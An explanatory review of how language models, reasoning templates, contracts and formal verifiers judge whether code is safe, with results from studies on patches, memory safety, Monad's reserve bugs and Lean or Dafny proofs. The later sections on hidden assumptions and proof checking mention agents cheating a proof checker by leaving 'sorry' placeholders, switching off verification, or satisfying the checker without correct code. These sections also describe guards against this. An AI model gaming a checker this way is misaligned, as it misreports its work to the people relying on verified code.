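One pair of patches for Django, a Python web framework, was meant to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. One patch used `format(year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other used `year % 100`. With an ordinary prompt, the model mistook `format` for Python's built-in function and concluded that both patches print "76" for the year 476. With the template, it had to trace the call and found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number.

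Ugare and Chandra chose 170 pairs of patches that were hard to judge, many of them similar on the surface but different in their results. The template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly (of 100) | 78 | 93 |
| Different pairs judged correctly (of 70) | 55 | 58 |
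| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Calling two different patches equivalent is the error here most like wrongly calling code safe. The template reduced these errors only from 15 to 12, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the opposite error, calling equivalent patches different, which fell from 22 to 7. In the 12 remaining errors of the first kind, the agent had typically failed to trace all the relevant paths or overlooked part of a test.

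The gains were similar on 200 patches, half of them correct, that an agent had written for real bugs. The model had to decide whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. The template raised accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 84.5% to 91.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some of the remaining errors, Opus assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed a library function's behaviour from its name when the source was missing. In others, it identified a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that the difference would not affect the tests.

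The results on two other tasks were weaker. In one, the agent saw a failing test and had to find the faulty lines in a Java project. Opus covered every faulty region within five guesses for 47.8% of 90 bugs with the template and 43.3% without it, a difference of four bugs. Sonnet found one fewer bug with the template. The other task had only 15 questions about how code behaves, and language models graded the answers. With the template, Opus's score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Sonnet's rose only from 84.2% to 84.8%.

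A completed template can make a wrong answer look thorough. Ugare and Chandra write that with the template "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their list of errors shows that it can, because nothing checks what the agent writes. In one answer, the agent carefully traced five functions but missed that later code already handled the edge case it had found.

### Checking what the model writes in the template

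*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the template on newer models and patches. The models had to judge whether a single patch would pass its tests, so the study does not exactly repeat Meta's. The paper also tested its own method, in which an ordinary program checks the model's entries. The program rejects a verdict if a required entry is missing, if the model cites a line of code that does not exist, or if the verdict contradicts a test result the model predicted earlier.

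The table shows how many bad patches two of the models rejected, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. SWE-bench-Live and DeepSWE are collections of programming tasks in real projects.

| Model and collection | Bad patches | Rejected, ordinary prompt | Rejected, template | Rejected, checked entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench-Live | 64 | 29 | 28 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSWE | 100 | 40 | 43 | 47 |
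| GLM-5, SWE-bench-Live | 64 | 10 | 11 | 28 |
| GLM-5, DeepSWE | 100 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 missed more than half of the bad patches in both collections, and the template alone made little difference. Checking the entries helped more, especially for GLM-5 on SWE-bench-Live. Part of that gain came from the models rejecting more patches in general, including good ones. On SWE-bench-Live, GLM-5 wrongly rejected about 11 of the 64 good patches, up from 4, and Opus about 9, also up from 4. Opus's overall accuracy on that collection rose only from 69.5% with the ordinary prompt to 70.8% with the checks.

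He et al. designed the method that performed best and ran the other two only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Their program also checks only that a cited line exists, not that it supports the model's claim.

Meta's template reduced both kinds of error, whereas asking GPT-4o for explanations made it reject more correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports a milder version of that trade-off for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 164 short exercises, also asking for an explanation and a repair reduced the number of faulty programs the model accepted from 4 to 1, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 59. That prompt puts the verdict first, so the explanation cannot correct it. Meta's template puts the conclusion last, which may be why it did better, but neither study tested the effect of order alone.

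### Contracts between functions

People who verify software formally usually analyse a program one function at a time. They give each function a contract made of a *precondition*, which must hold when the function starts, and a *postcondition*, which the function guarantees if it finishes. Anyone checking code that calls the function can then rely on the contract and ignore the function's body. *HoarePrompt* (2025) had language models write such conditions in ordinary English to judge whether code met its requirements. Li and Song use English contracts in NLForge, their method for checking memory safety function by function.

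NLForge begins by listing a program's functions and working out which ones call which. The model starts with functions that call no others and writes down what memory each one reserves, frees and initialises, and what it requires of its callers. It then moves up to their callers. In the last pass, the model checks each function's body, with the contracts of the functions it calls inserted as comments at each call. A small invented program shows why this can help:

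```
void drop(int *p) { free(p); }

int main(void) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
    drop(p);
    *p = 1;
}
```

The contract for `drop` would require that p has not been freed before the call and state that `drop` frees it. When the model checks `main`, the contract shows next to the call that p is no longer valid, so the write on the next line is a fault. In a program with hundreds of functions, the line that frees the memory could be far from the line that uses it.

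Li and Song compared NLForge with the single-prompt baseline on the same SV-COMP programs. Each cell gives the single-prompt count, then the count with contracts.

| Model | Programs | Faulty programs called safe | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Juliet | 0 → 0 | 153 → 96 |
| | Data structure | 13 → 6 | 110 → 206 |
| | Control flow | 5 → 0 | 4 → 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Juliet | 4 → 25 | 307 → 183 |
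| | Data structure | 26 → 65 | 176 → 177 |
| | Control flow | 35 → 23 | 7 → 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (compressed) | Juliet | 44 → 31 | 63 → 137 |
| | Data structure | 130 → 57 | 42 → 139 |
| | Control flow | 44 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| All three | All | 301 → 216 | 863 → 948 |

With the contracts, the models missed 85 fewer faults but raised 85 more false alarms, so the total number of errors did not change. In the control-flow group, however, misses fell from 84 to 32 and false alarms fell from 12 to 10. The programs in this group are largely real-world code, and the facts that decide whether they are safe often have to pass through several functions. This result is the best evidence that the contracts improved the models' reasoning rather than only making them more suspicious, although the group has only 23 correct programs on which a model could raise a false alarm.

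Results were worse on the data-structure programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 7 fewer faults there but flagged 96 more correct programs, which raised its false-alarm rate from 23% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed more than twice as many faults and raised no fewer false alarms. Li and Song point out that mistakes in the contracts can spread. If the contract for `drop` omitted that it frees p, the check of `main` would probably miss the fault. If a contract omitted that a function initialises some memory, every caller that reads it could draw a false alarm. A weaker model is likely to write more faulty contracts, which may explain Gemini's results.

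In a larger comparison, Li and Song ran NLForge with four models on 2,786 tasks, 1,266 of them faulty:

| Model with NLForge | Faulty programs called safe (of 1,266) | Correct programs flagged (of 1,520) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 (0.3%) | 354 (23%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B (compressed) | 85 (7%) | 330 (22%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 106 (8%) | 424 (28%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 165 (13%) | 230 (15%) |

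The method was the same for all four models, but GPT-5.4 missed about 40 times as many faults as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also raised the fewest false alarms. Li and Song do not report single-prompt results for GPT-5.4, so their study doesn't show whether the contracts helped it.

NLForge can work without a human specification because it checks general properties, such as never using freed memory. The model infers the contracts from the code it is checking, so they describe what each function does, which may differ from what its programmer intended.

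### Training on records of exact analysis

A model could also learn precise reasoning in training. Bayer and colleagues tried this with Soteria, a tool for *symbolic execution*, which follows a program's paths with symbols in place of concrete inputs, as the region decomposition engine does. They ran Soteria on about a million C files from public repositories and obtained about 34,000 usable traces, which record each step and what Soteria had inferred about memory at that point. They then trained Qwen3-8B for about ten minutes on eight processors, using only the 3,208 traces in which Soteria had proved that a fault occurs on every feasible input.

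The trained model answers without Soteria. The table gives percentages on the balanced set of 500 SV-COMP tasks.

| Model and training | Thinking mode | Violations caught | Holding properties confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Off | 49.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | On | 48.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3,208 fault traces | Off | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3,208 fault traces | On | 67.3 | 78.0 |
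| Qwen3-8B, same C files without traces | Off | 40.2 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, all 34,495 traces | Off | 39.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, two traces in the prompt | Off | 41.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | On | 77.8 | 95.2 |

With thinking off, training raised the share of violations the model caught by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share of properties that held and were confirmed by 10.7 points. This seems to reflect a greater readiness to report faults more than better reading of the code. The gain was clearer when the trained model also had thinking on. It then caught 67.3% of violations, compared with 49.4% for the untrained model with thinking off.

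The accompanying fall from 90.7% to 78.0% on holding properties came from unfinished answers. In 13.4% of tasks, the trained model used up the space for its answer before it reached a verdict, which counted as an error. Among finished answers, it confirmed 90.8% of the holding properties and caught 77.1% of the violations, compared with 91.2% and 50.8% for the untrained model. The trained model's figures may be somewhat too high, because the tasks it failed to finish were probably harder than average. Tripling the space raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and the model still left at least a tenth of the tasks unfinished.

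In the other rows, training on the same C files without the traces made the model worse at catching violations, so extra exposure to C does not explain the gain. Training on all the traces instead of a selection also hurt. The format of the traces mattered too. When Bayer and colleagues stripped the web-page markup from the 3,208 traces, the trained model caught only 33.2% of violations with thinking on, mainly because it left 45% of its answers unfinished. A method this sensitive to formatting may not transfer easily to other tools or models.

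The gains extended to faults that Soteria does not look for. With thinking on, training raised the share of data races caught from 45% to 69% and the share of termination violations caught from 82.5% to 94.5%. The trained model also caught the fault in the array program that reads A[1024], which the untrained model had missed.

Bayer and colleagues tested 28 configurations on the same 500 tasks, with no separate set for choosing the best one, so the best result is probably a little too high. Selection alone could hardly explain an 18-point gain, though. The untrained Qwen3-32B with thinking on still did better on both measures, so a user who can run the larger model gains more from switching to it than from training the smaller one.

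### The Monad bugs

Category Labs develops software for Monad, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Its 2026 report describes faults found during formal verification or testing, and how well language models did when examining the same designs and code.

Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them. When they accept a transaction, they have only the sender's balance from a few blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent money since then. Monad therefore reserves 10 MON, its currency, for fees. It reverses a transaction if payments other than fees would cut into an account's reserve, although it allows some accounts to be emptied under certain conditions. The main safety property is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it executes. A violation would abort the block's execution and halt the chain.

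The most instructive fault was in the C++ code that protects the reserve. To save time, Monad executes transactions in parallel, using balances that may be out of date. It records each transaction's assumptions about balances and later checks whether they held. A new feature had relaxed these assumptions, so a transfer of 85 MON, for example, required only that the account held at least 85. The reserve check, written separately, read the balance without recording an assumption of its own.

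Suppose an account subject to the reserve appears to hold 100 MON and sends 85. That leaves 15, so the reserve check passes. If an earlier transaction had already reduced the balance to 92, the transfer would leave only 7 MON and should be reversed. But 92 is more than 85, so the recorded assumption holds and the transfer stands. The account may then be unable to pay the fee for its next transaction. This kind of fault crashed one computer on Monad's test network, and Category Labs fixed it before the public launch.

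In June 2026, Category Labs gave the faulty code and a description of the design to Claude Opus 4.8 at a very high effort setting. Claude missed the fault in repeated trials, and the only bug it reported in the C++ code was not real. The company then gave it a specification of the function, written for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and asked for a detailed proof sketch on paper. Claude missed the fault again and produced a bogus argument that the code was correct. It found the fault when Category Labs asked it, in the same conversation, to look for a counterexample to the specification.

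The report covers three other faults. An early design checked only the sender's balance, although a transaction could also drain another account that had let a program act for it. Another design let users adjust their reserves, but for several blocks after a user raised the reserve, it could accept transactions that were unable to pay their fees. In the third, C++ code read past the end of one 32-byte array into the next. The bytes are adjacent in memory, but C++ does not define what happens, so a compiler may produce code that gives wrong results.

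| Fault | Date (2026) | Model | Request | Found the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sender checked | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review the design | No, but found another real fault |
| Adjustable reserve | January | GPT-5.2 | Prove a design of its own, compare the two, then seek a counterexample | Yes, at the last step |
| Adjustable reserve | March | GPT-5.4 | Review the design | Yes |
| Adjustable reserve | March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Review the design | No |
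| Adjustable reserve | March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt a Rocq proof | Yes |
| Adjustable reserve | March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review the design | No, and reported false bugs |
| Adjustable reserve | March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review it with an old proof of a different design | Yes |
| Adjustable reserve | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review the design | Yes |
| Missing balance assumption | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review the code and design | No |
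| Missing balance assumption | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Sketch a proof from the specification | No, and gave a bogus proof |
| Missing balance assumption | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Seek a counterexample, in the same conversation | Yes |
| Read past an array | Not given | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review the code for undefined behaviour | No |

The newer Claude model found the adjustable-reserve fault in an ordinary review, while its predecessor had needed to attempt a proof. Category Labs cautions that material from its earlier proofs may have entered the training data of newer Anthropic models. This could not have helped Claude with the last two faults in the table, which Category Labs had never discussed with Anthropic's models before these trials. Category Labs also considers its sample too small for definite conclusions. It chose the faults with hindsight, and it has a stake in formal verification,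 since it uses the method and advertises jobs in it in the report.

### The specification or the question

Claude already had the Rocq specification when it wrote the bogus proof sketch, so the specification alone did not expose the fault. Claude succeeded after it was asked for a counterexample, and that request may have made the difference. But Category Labs does not report asking for a counterexample with only the C++ code and the design, so the request might have failed without the specification. The request also gave Claude another attempt and may have hinted that the proof was wrong.

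GPT-5.2's trial went similarly. The model proved its own design correct and found that Category Labs' design accepted more transactions, but did not mention that some of these could not pay their fees. When the company asked for a counterexample, the model produced one on the first attempt.

A better experiment would start new conversations for each combination of specification and request. It would also include correct code, because a model asked for a counterexample may invent one. All the trials in the table used faulty designs or code, so they give no false-alarm rate for any request.

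VIBEPASS gives broader evidence that the question put to a model matters. When models were told that a program had a fault, they could find an input that broke about a third of the programs they had wrongly called correct. They had the contest problem's description both times, so the gain did not come from a new specification. It may have come partly from knowing that a fault existed, which a user checking new code does not know.

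Category Labs now writes the formal property first, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again before attempting a proof. It works in this order because its agents had often spent days trying to prove false properties. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system for developing formal proofs, gives the same reason for letting its agents challenge a claim as well as try to prove it.

A search for counterexamples also depends on a correct specification. In *Verification Trap* (2026), when prompts falsely stated that a program's input list was sorted, the models wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the inputs that could have revealed a fault hidden by the false statement. Category Labs had an advantage because its staff had already written many specifications for the reserve system and considered the right one for the faulty function obvious.

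## What formal tools add

With a formal tool, a solver or proof checker, rather than the language model, determines whether the code is safe. The model only prepares the problem and explains the result, but a mistake in either step can still lead to unsafe code being called safe.

### From Python code to a proof

CodeLogician is the tool that supplied the reference answers for code-logic-bench. It first uses a language model to translate the Python program into the Imandra Modeling Language, a form of the OCaml language in which a function cannot change anything outside itself. A loop becomes a function that calls itself, and a variable that changes becomes an input passed from one call to the next.

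If the program uses a library that the language model cannot translate, the model declares an *opaque function*, which has input and output types but no definition. The model or the user can add an *axiom*, an assumption about what that function does, for example that a random number generator never returns a negative number. The reasoning engine ImandraX then checks the translation for problems such as mismatched types, missing definitions and functions that may never finish. If ImandraX rejects the translation, the model tries again or asks the user for help.

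Next, the language model writes the property as a function that returns true or false, and ImandraX tries to prove that the result is true for every input. ImandraX looks for counterexamples by following recursive calls to a limited depth. It can prove a property at any depth by induction, which shows that the property holds in the simplest case and carries over from each case to the next. It can also divide the inputs into regions, and a code generator turns the sample input from each region into a test. Finally, the language model reports the results in words.

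The proof does not cover the written explanation. In a case study by Lin and colleagues on the London Stock Exchange's fees, a trade costs 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of its value, with a minimum of 11 pence. They correctly give £2,444.44 as the trade size below which the minimum applies, but then write that 11 pence on a £1,000 trade is an effective rate of 11 basis points, or 24 times the stated rate. It is actually 1.1 basis points, or 2.4 times the stated rate. The engine could not have caught this error, whether a person or a language model made it.

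### What the gain of 41 to 47 points measures

Lin and colleagues report that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in reasoning accuracy. They get this range by subtracting the models' average scores without the tool from CodeLogician's 100%. CodeLogician was certain to score 100% because its own answers were the answer key. The gap therefore shows how far the models' answers differed from CodeLogician's, not how much more accurate a model becomes when it uses the tool.

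An independent test would give the same model the same questions with and without CodeLogician, and mark the answers against a key produced by another method. For small programs, trying every input would be enough to produce the key. The model should also answer the questions with an ordinary Python interpreter, since a short script might be enough to count regions or find a counterexample. The test should include both faulty and correct programs, and the results should list false-safe verdicts, false alarms and unanswered questions separately, along with the cost.

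*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a different task, repairing 500 real faults in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the repairs with and without a verifier, and hidden tests determined whether each one succeeded. The ranges cover three verification systems.

| What the model received | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the fault report and the project | 85.0% |
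| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change, without a verifier | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The verifier made almost no difference when the model had to write its own specification. A correct specification helped a great deal, but only partly because it showed the model where to make the change. The specification did not need to be formal, since a structured one in English led to a 97.8% success rate on the same tests.

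Ma and colleagues still argue for formal specifications, because tests can miss faults. Of the 425 unaided repairs that passed the tests, 134 behaved differently from the developers' repair on inputs that auditing models found. The same audit lowered the success rate of repairs made with the English specification to 80.0%, while 93.6% to 95.0% of those made with a formal specification passed both the tests and the verifier. The two checks are not equivalent, because the audit compared a repair with the developers' version, whereas the verifier checked only what the specification covers.

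### An order that expires too soon

Anyone can check a counterexample without an answer key by running the program on it. Lin and colleagues describe one in a program that models auctions on the London Stock Exchange. Imandra had extended the exchange's published rules for this example, so the counterexample is not evidence of a fault in the exchange's own system.

The exchange collects orders during an *auction call* and then matches them all at once, a step called *uncrossing*. If an order's expiry time falls during the auction call, the order must stay valid until uncrossing has finished, so that it can be included.

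The program is meant to ensure this by keeping such orders valid until one tick of its clock after the scheduled uncrossing. But another feature postpones the uncrossing for an extension period if market orders (orders to trade at whatever price is available) remain. The protected orders are still valid only until one tick after the originally scheduled time.

ImandraX's counterexample starts at tick 2699. The uncrossing is scheduled for tick 2700, when the order also expires. Market orders remain, and the extension lasts one tick. On every tick, the program checks the order before the auction.

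| Tick | Order | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | Stays valid, because its protection lasts until 2701 | Does not complete, because the extension lasts until 2701 |
| 2701 | Expires | Completes |

With the extension, the auction completes and the order expires at the same tick, 2701, but the order expires first and misses the auction. Without the extension, the auction would complete at 2700 and the order would expire at 2701, as the rule requires.

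Lin and colleagues write that traditional testing would probably miss this fault because it needs such specific timing. Tracing their published code with other values suggests that the fault also occurs with other timings. If the extension lasts two ticks, the order still expires at 2701, but the auction completes at 2702. With any longer extension, every order due to expire during the call also disappears before the auction completes. A test with a longer extension would therefore expose the fault easily if it checked the exchange's rule.

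Lin and colleagues gave ImandraX a different property, that an order never expires in the same tick as the uncrossing. The run with the two-tick extension satisfies this property but breaks the exchange's rule. A program that completed the auction and then expired the order within the same tick would obey the rule but violate the property. The counterexample revealed a real fault only because two delays happened to coincide.

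The paper reports no attempt by a language model to find this fault without CodeLogician, so the case does not show that the tool was necessary. A model might have found the fault if asked for a counterexample, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with one of the faults in Category Labs' code.

### A solver on the clinical rule sets

Unlike the CodeLogician comparison, CIV-Bench has an independent answer key, because its answers came from exhaustive search rather than a solver. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports that the Waymark team tested a verifier built on the solver Z3 against this key.

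For a list of rules, Z3 decides whether any input breaks the property. For a state machine, the verifier looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, then tries to extend the result to runs of any length by induction, with a time limit. It reports "unknown" if Z3 cannot decide. The team also ran each system on any counterexamples, to confirm that the violations occur.

The verifier found all 612 violations, raised no false alarms on the 220 correct systems, and never returned "unknown". It took about 3 milliseconds per item. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these items either, but took about 2,000 times as long.

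GPT-5.5's perfect score is evidence that it would rarely be wrong about similar systems, while the solver's proof covers every input to the particular system it examined, if the team encoded that system and its property correctly. These systems were small enough to check exhaustively anyway, so the benchmark doesn't show how the verifier would perform on systems too large to check this way, where a solver would be most useful.

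The team also encoded three published medical guidelines and checked that each encoding satisfied a safety property. They then introduced a realistic copying error into each one. In the guideline on infants with fever, for example, they left out the rule against sending home a baby with a high neutrophil count (a white blood cell measure). The verifier found a counterexample, a 22-day-old with a high count and otherwise normal results whom the faulty version would send home. A 21-day-old would not have exposed the error, because the guideline requires hospital admission for every baby that young.

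### When the proved program is not the real one

A proof about a translation of a program may not apply to the original. In another of Lin and colleagues' case studies, a program calculates what trading parties owe one another, and CodeLogician reported that a negative payment breaks one of the program's rules. But the Python program printed in the paper rejects negative payments before doing any calculation. The printed version may already include part of the repair. Running the counterexample on it would have revealed that it differs from the translation.

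That mismatch would cause a false alarm. The opposite mismatch, where the translation contains a check that the original program lacks, is more dangerous because the engine could correctly prove the translation safe even though the original is faulty.

Researchers can look for such differences by running both versions on the same inputs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* for programs in the language Rust, which they translated into Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. Of 2,356 programming problems, 2,045 yielded a program that passed its tests, could be translated, and gave the same outputs in both languages. Ma and colleagues compared their formal versions with the real Python functions on at least 100,000 generated inputs each. For two of their three verification systems, this required another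 translation by a language model, which they call the weakest link in their guarantee. Agreement on many inputs is good evidence, but as with any testing, the two versions could still differ on inputs that weren't tried.

### Proofs of too little

A verifier can also prove a property that is too weak to matter. This small program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

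```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the postcondition. Dafny would accept this program because 0 is at least 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Without that line, Dafny would have no claim about the result to prove and would check only basic properties, such as whether the program terminates.

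In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny programs for short exercises, using a prompt from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed a strict set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed them. Treating "verified" as "correct" would have given a false-safe verdict on each of those programs.

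The prompt is a likely reason for the missing postconditions, because its example program had none. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to a separate specification. Still, 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% failed on another. These failures could come from weak specifications, mistakes in the translation to Rust, or mistakes in the tests.

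Specifications for real software more often leave something out. When Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications from fault reports, only 56% passed an audit by other language models. The most common problem, in 42.5% of the specifications, was covering only part of the required behaviour. A repair could satisfy such a specification and still get the behaviour it leaves out wrong.

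In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when agents had to translate Python programs into Lean and choose what to prove. Lean accepted the form of every file from Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on a scale from 0 to 1, these agents' theorems scored at most 0.105 for matching those chosen by human curators. A language model assigned the scores, and a useful theorem could score low if it differed from the curators' choices.

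### Hidden assumptions and missing answers

An axiom can make a faulty program look safe. A proof that assumes a library function always returns a sorted list doesn't cover cases where the list is unsorted. Contradictory axioms are worse because they can be used to prove anything, including that the program is safe. In Ma and colleagues' audit, up to 5% of the specifications contained a faulty axiom, depending on the verification system.

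Proof languages also let users skip steps. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny has a setting that turns off verification for part of a program. These are useful while a proof is unfinished, but an agent rewarded for finishing could use them to cheat.

Treating "unknown" as "safe" is a simpler mistake. The Waymark team's verifier briefly did this during the evaluation, when a fault made it report that a property held even though Z3 had timed out. The team noticed because it had an independent answer key, which users of a verifier normally lack. A search with limited depth carries a similar risk, because even if it finds no violation within ten steps, there may be one at step eleven.

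### Checking the proof's surroundings

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that a model has little room to cheat in the proof itself, in response to the concern that it may learn to satisfy the proof checker without writing correct code. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every step, follows fixed rules, and serious faults in it are rare. The main weakness is the specification, which they consider easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended behaviour in one place. The Lean files they wrote for six real faults in Python libraries had a median length of 28 lines.

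One of those six shows why review is still hard. A function in SymPy, a mathematics library, should list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no item in its original place. It compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so for the sequence 1, 0 it accepted 1, 0 itself. Amrollahi and colleagues specify that whenever the function accepts a candidate, every item must have moved. This exposes the fault, but a function that rejected every candidate would also satisfy the specification. They left out the requirement that the function accept every rearrangement in which all items have moved, because they only wanted to catch this fault. A reviewer who didn't know that would have to notice a missing requirement, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

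Replaying a counterexample on the original program guards against false alarms but not against false-safe verdicts, because a proof of safety comes with no counterexample. A better check for false-safe verdicts is whether the specification rejects programs known to be wrong. Ma and colleagues required each of their reference specifications to reject the unrepaired code and most versions of the repaired code that had one small change introduced. The Dafny example above would fail such a check, because the verifier still accepts the program after `r := 0` is changed to `r := 1`.

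Ganguly and colleagues guard against cheating in the proof. One agent writes the statement, and another must prove or refute it without changing it. A separate program then checks that the file contains no `sorry` and uses only approved axioms. A refutation is also useful, because it shows that either the program or the specification is wrong.

### How often models complete the proofs

Language models have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs about code. The clearest evidence comes from VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean with specifications written in advance.

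| Date of publication | Model or system | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 4.9% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 189 (15%) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 35 of 189 (19%) |
| May 2026 | Claude Code with Lean tools | 136 of 183 (74%) |
| May 2026 | Numina-Lean-Agent | 159 of 183 (87%) |
| October 2026 | EasyProver with Claude Fable 5 | 189 of 189 |

The first figure comes from *VERINA*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the next two come from Amrollahi and colleagues. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the two results from May, which cover only the 183 tasks judged correct in its audit. The last result is from Ganguly and colleagues, who count a task as complete if their system proves or refutes the statement.

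Better tools around the models explain part of this rise. Amrollahi and colleagues gave their models up to 50 attempts at each proof, with Lean's error messages after each attempt, but the models also had to write the program first. The systems from May could search for useful theorems and test their ideas as they worked. EasyProver, which used Claude Fable 5 without any extra training, lets an agent hand parts of a proof to other agents, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents.

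Models' success also depends on the verification language. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported that models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification in 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny leaves much of the proof to a solver, whereas in Lean the model usually has to write more of it itself.

EasyProver also settled 597 of 600 statements from NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial software verification. Because these tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder benchmark from their translated Rust programs. Its proofs often have to show that the answer is right, that no calculation overflows, and that no access falls outside a list. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 such statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. The generator deliberately produces some false statements, so if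 the sample included any, even a perfect system would have proved fewer than 2,000.

Success rates are much lower when the model has to write the specification as well as the program and the proof. On competitive programming problems in Rust, Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in 7.8% of its attempts with Claude Opus 4.7. They cite earlier results of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 alone. All three figures predate any published result for Claude Fable 5 on this task, and such figures can go out of date quickly, as they did on VERINA.
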